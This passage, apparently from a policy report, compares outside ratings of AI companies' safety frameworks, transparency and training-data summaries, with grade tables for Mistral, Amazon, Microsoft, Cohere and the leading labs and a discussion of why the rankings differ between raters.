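| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.33) |

Mistral finished last. The panel recommended that it publish a full safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It also wrote that the company's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk.

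Risk assessment is the closest of the six domains to what a system card contains. It covers dangerous-capability tests, uplift studies, outside review and testing before release. The experts judge what a company did for its current flagship, not what it promised. Even the leaders, which publish long cards, earned only a C+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four months before Mistral previewed Large 4, so Mistral's F does not reflect that model's staged release or its refusal rate on cyber requests.

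The overall grade covers more than documentation. The governance category includes a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers, and the current harms category includes military work, which the institute reports that Mistral seeks. Of the ten information-sharing indicators, one gives credit for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company could document its models thoroughly and still miss both.

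The institute chose companies by their place on a public leaderboard, their continued investment in frontier models and their region, with at least one from Europe. Mistral is the only European company, so its inclusion doesn't show that the institute considers its models as capable as the others. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere are not included, and they were also missing from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The leaders' averages barely changed between the two editions. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its average fell from 2.31 to 2.28, so the averages are more informative than the letter grades.

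### Scores for safety frameworks

The study by Stelling and colleagues covers policies, not model cards. An earlier version, from 2024, also counted system cards and research papers. The researchers dropped those because companies publish very different amounts and a paper may describe a practice the company has since abandoned.

They drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score could be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework met the criterion, and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm commitments. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The criteria fall into four dimensions with equal weight:

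- **Risk identification** covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable thresholds express that.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

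| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Amazon | Microsoft | Cohere | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 11% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 16% | 13% | 5% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 23% | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 8% | 18% |

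Amazon and Microsoft both scored at the median, only two points behind Google DeepMind, and both beat it on governance. Cohere came last. Mistral has no score because it had no framework to grade. A company that matched the best of its rivals on each criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic scored well below what its competitors had shown to be possible.

The three companies did better on some of the detailed marks. Amazon had the highest score of any company for securing its models, 74%, after describing its security over nearly three pages and naming specific encryption standards. Microsoft did best on naming the people responsible for each risk. Cohere did best on ranking risks by severity and likelihood, though it scored zero for how it checks models for dangerous capabilities.

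Microsoft received 64% for its commitments to share evaluation results, the same as OpenAI and more than Google DeepMind. But six months later it released MAI-Thinking-1 without a published rating under its framework. Microsoft has revised the framework since the study came out, so its 18% score may no longer apply.

### Grades for training-data summaries

The AI Act requires summaries of training data, and the AI Accountability Lab checks them against the official European template. The lab's transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Its usefulness score reflects how easily readers can access and understand the information. The lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives Amazon's results, and its *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gives Microsoft's for an image-generation model.

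| Measure | Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | MAI-Image-2 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 71.9%, C+ | 70.1%, C+ |
| Usefulness | 62.3%, C+ | 46.2%, D+ |
| Transparency of the section on public datasets | 51.5% | 29.8% |
| Accessibility of the whole summary | 57.9% | 13.6% |
| Completeness of the section on data processing | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Amazon's and Microsoft's summaries are about equally transparent, but Microsoft's information is much harder for readers to get at. Amazon did not list the large public datasets it used, which the template asks for. Both companies scored lowest on completeness in the data processing section, the part of the template most closely related to safety, where providers explain how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

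The lab found that both summaries mostly followed the template's structure, and that Microsoft had added some generally helpful fields. Neither evaluation compares its model with one from a leading laboratory. The grades don't measure how dangerous a model is, since a company could earn an A for describing the training data of a model that nobody had tested.

### Why the rankings reverse

Whether Amazon or OpenAI scores higher depends on the rater. Stanford gave Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 18% and OpenAI 33%.

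Amazon leads OpenAI by about four indicators out of 100 in Stanford's scoring. Stanford credited Amazon for explaining how it acquires training data, for example, but raters of safety frameworks give no marks for that. OpenAI scored 90% for having a board committee that can reverse management's safety decisions, while Amazon scored 10% or less on the same criterion. OpenAI also leads the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment domain because it runs broad tests and works with outside testers. Amazon therefore ranks slightly higher for readers who care mainly about data, but OpenAI is well ahead for those who care mainly about severe risk.

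IBM is a more extreme case. It scored 95 on Stanford's index, the highest in any edition, because it gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data. Yet at METR's last count, it had not produced the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

Of the four companies, Microsoft would probably have the widest gap between its Stanford and Future of Life Institute scores. The MAI-Thinking-1 report covers data, computing and architecture in a depth that Stanford rewards, but it leaves out the dangerous-capability tests that matter most to the institute. Neither organisation has scored the report.

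Mistral does badly on both kinds of rating, even though they count different things. Its scores are low partly because it neither sent Stanford a report nor answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Amazon did send Stanford a report. None of the four companies appears to have published a reply to its scores.

### The disputed questions

The ratings are most useful for judging whether the leaders' practice spread. Amazon and Microsoft did far better in METR's comparison, which counted the elements in each framework, than in the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, which judged how specific and binding the commitments were. This suggests that Amazon and Microsoft adopted the outline of the leaders' frameworks but much less of the detail. However, Google DeepMind, one of the leaders, did little better, with a score of 20%.

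In Stanford's index, the five developers of open-weight models as a group scored higher than the eight closed ones in every part, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were still in the bottom half. A company that releases its weights may therefore still document them badly. The European Open Source AI Index suggests the same about Mistral Large 3, though its entry cites pages about the much smaller Mistral 7B as evidence. None of these ratings measures how often outsiders test the weights, which is what Mistral's defence depends on.

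The criteria reward detailed plans for severe risks, which Cohere argues deserve less attention. Cohere's 8% therefore mostly reflects a disagreement it had already stated openly, and does little to settle whether a company can focus on business risks instead of catastrophic ones. In Stanford's results, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest for data, computing and other inputs. Selling to businesses, as Cohere does, evidently need not stop a company from being open about how it built its models.

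Outside raters have done the least work on whether a technical report can replace a system card, because nobody has scored MAI-Thinking-1's documents as a whole. Newer comparisons don't fill this gap. The website Free Systems has turned 28 model cards into trading cards that compare developers' safety evidence and show where information is missing. The set includes two Mistral models but none from Amazon, Microsoft or Cohere.
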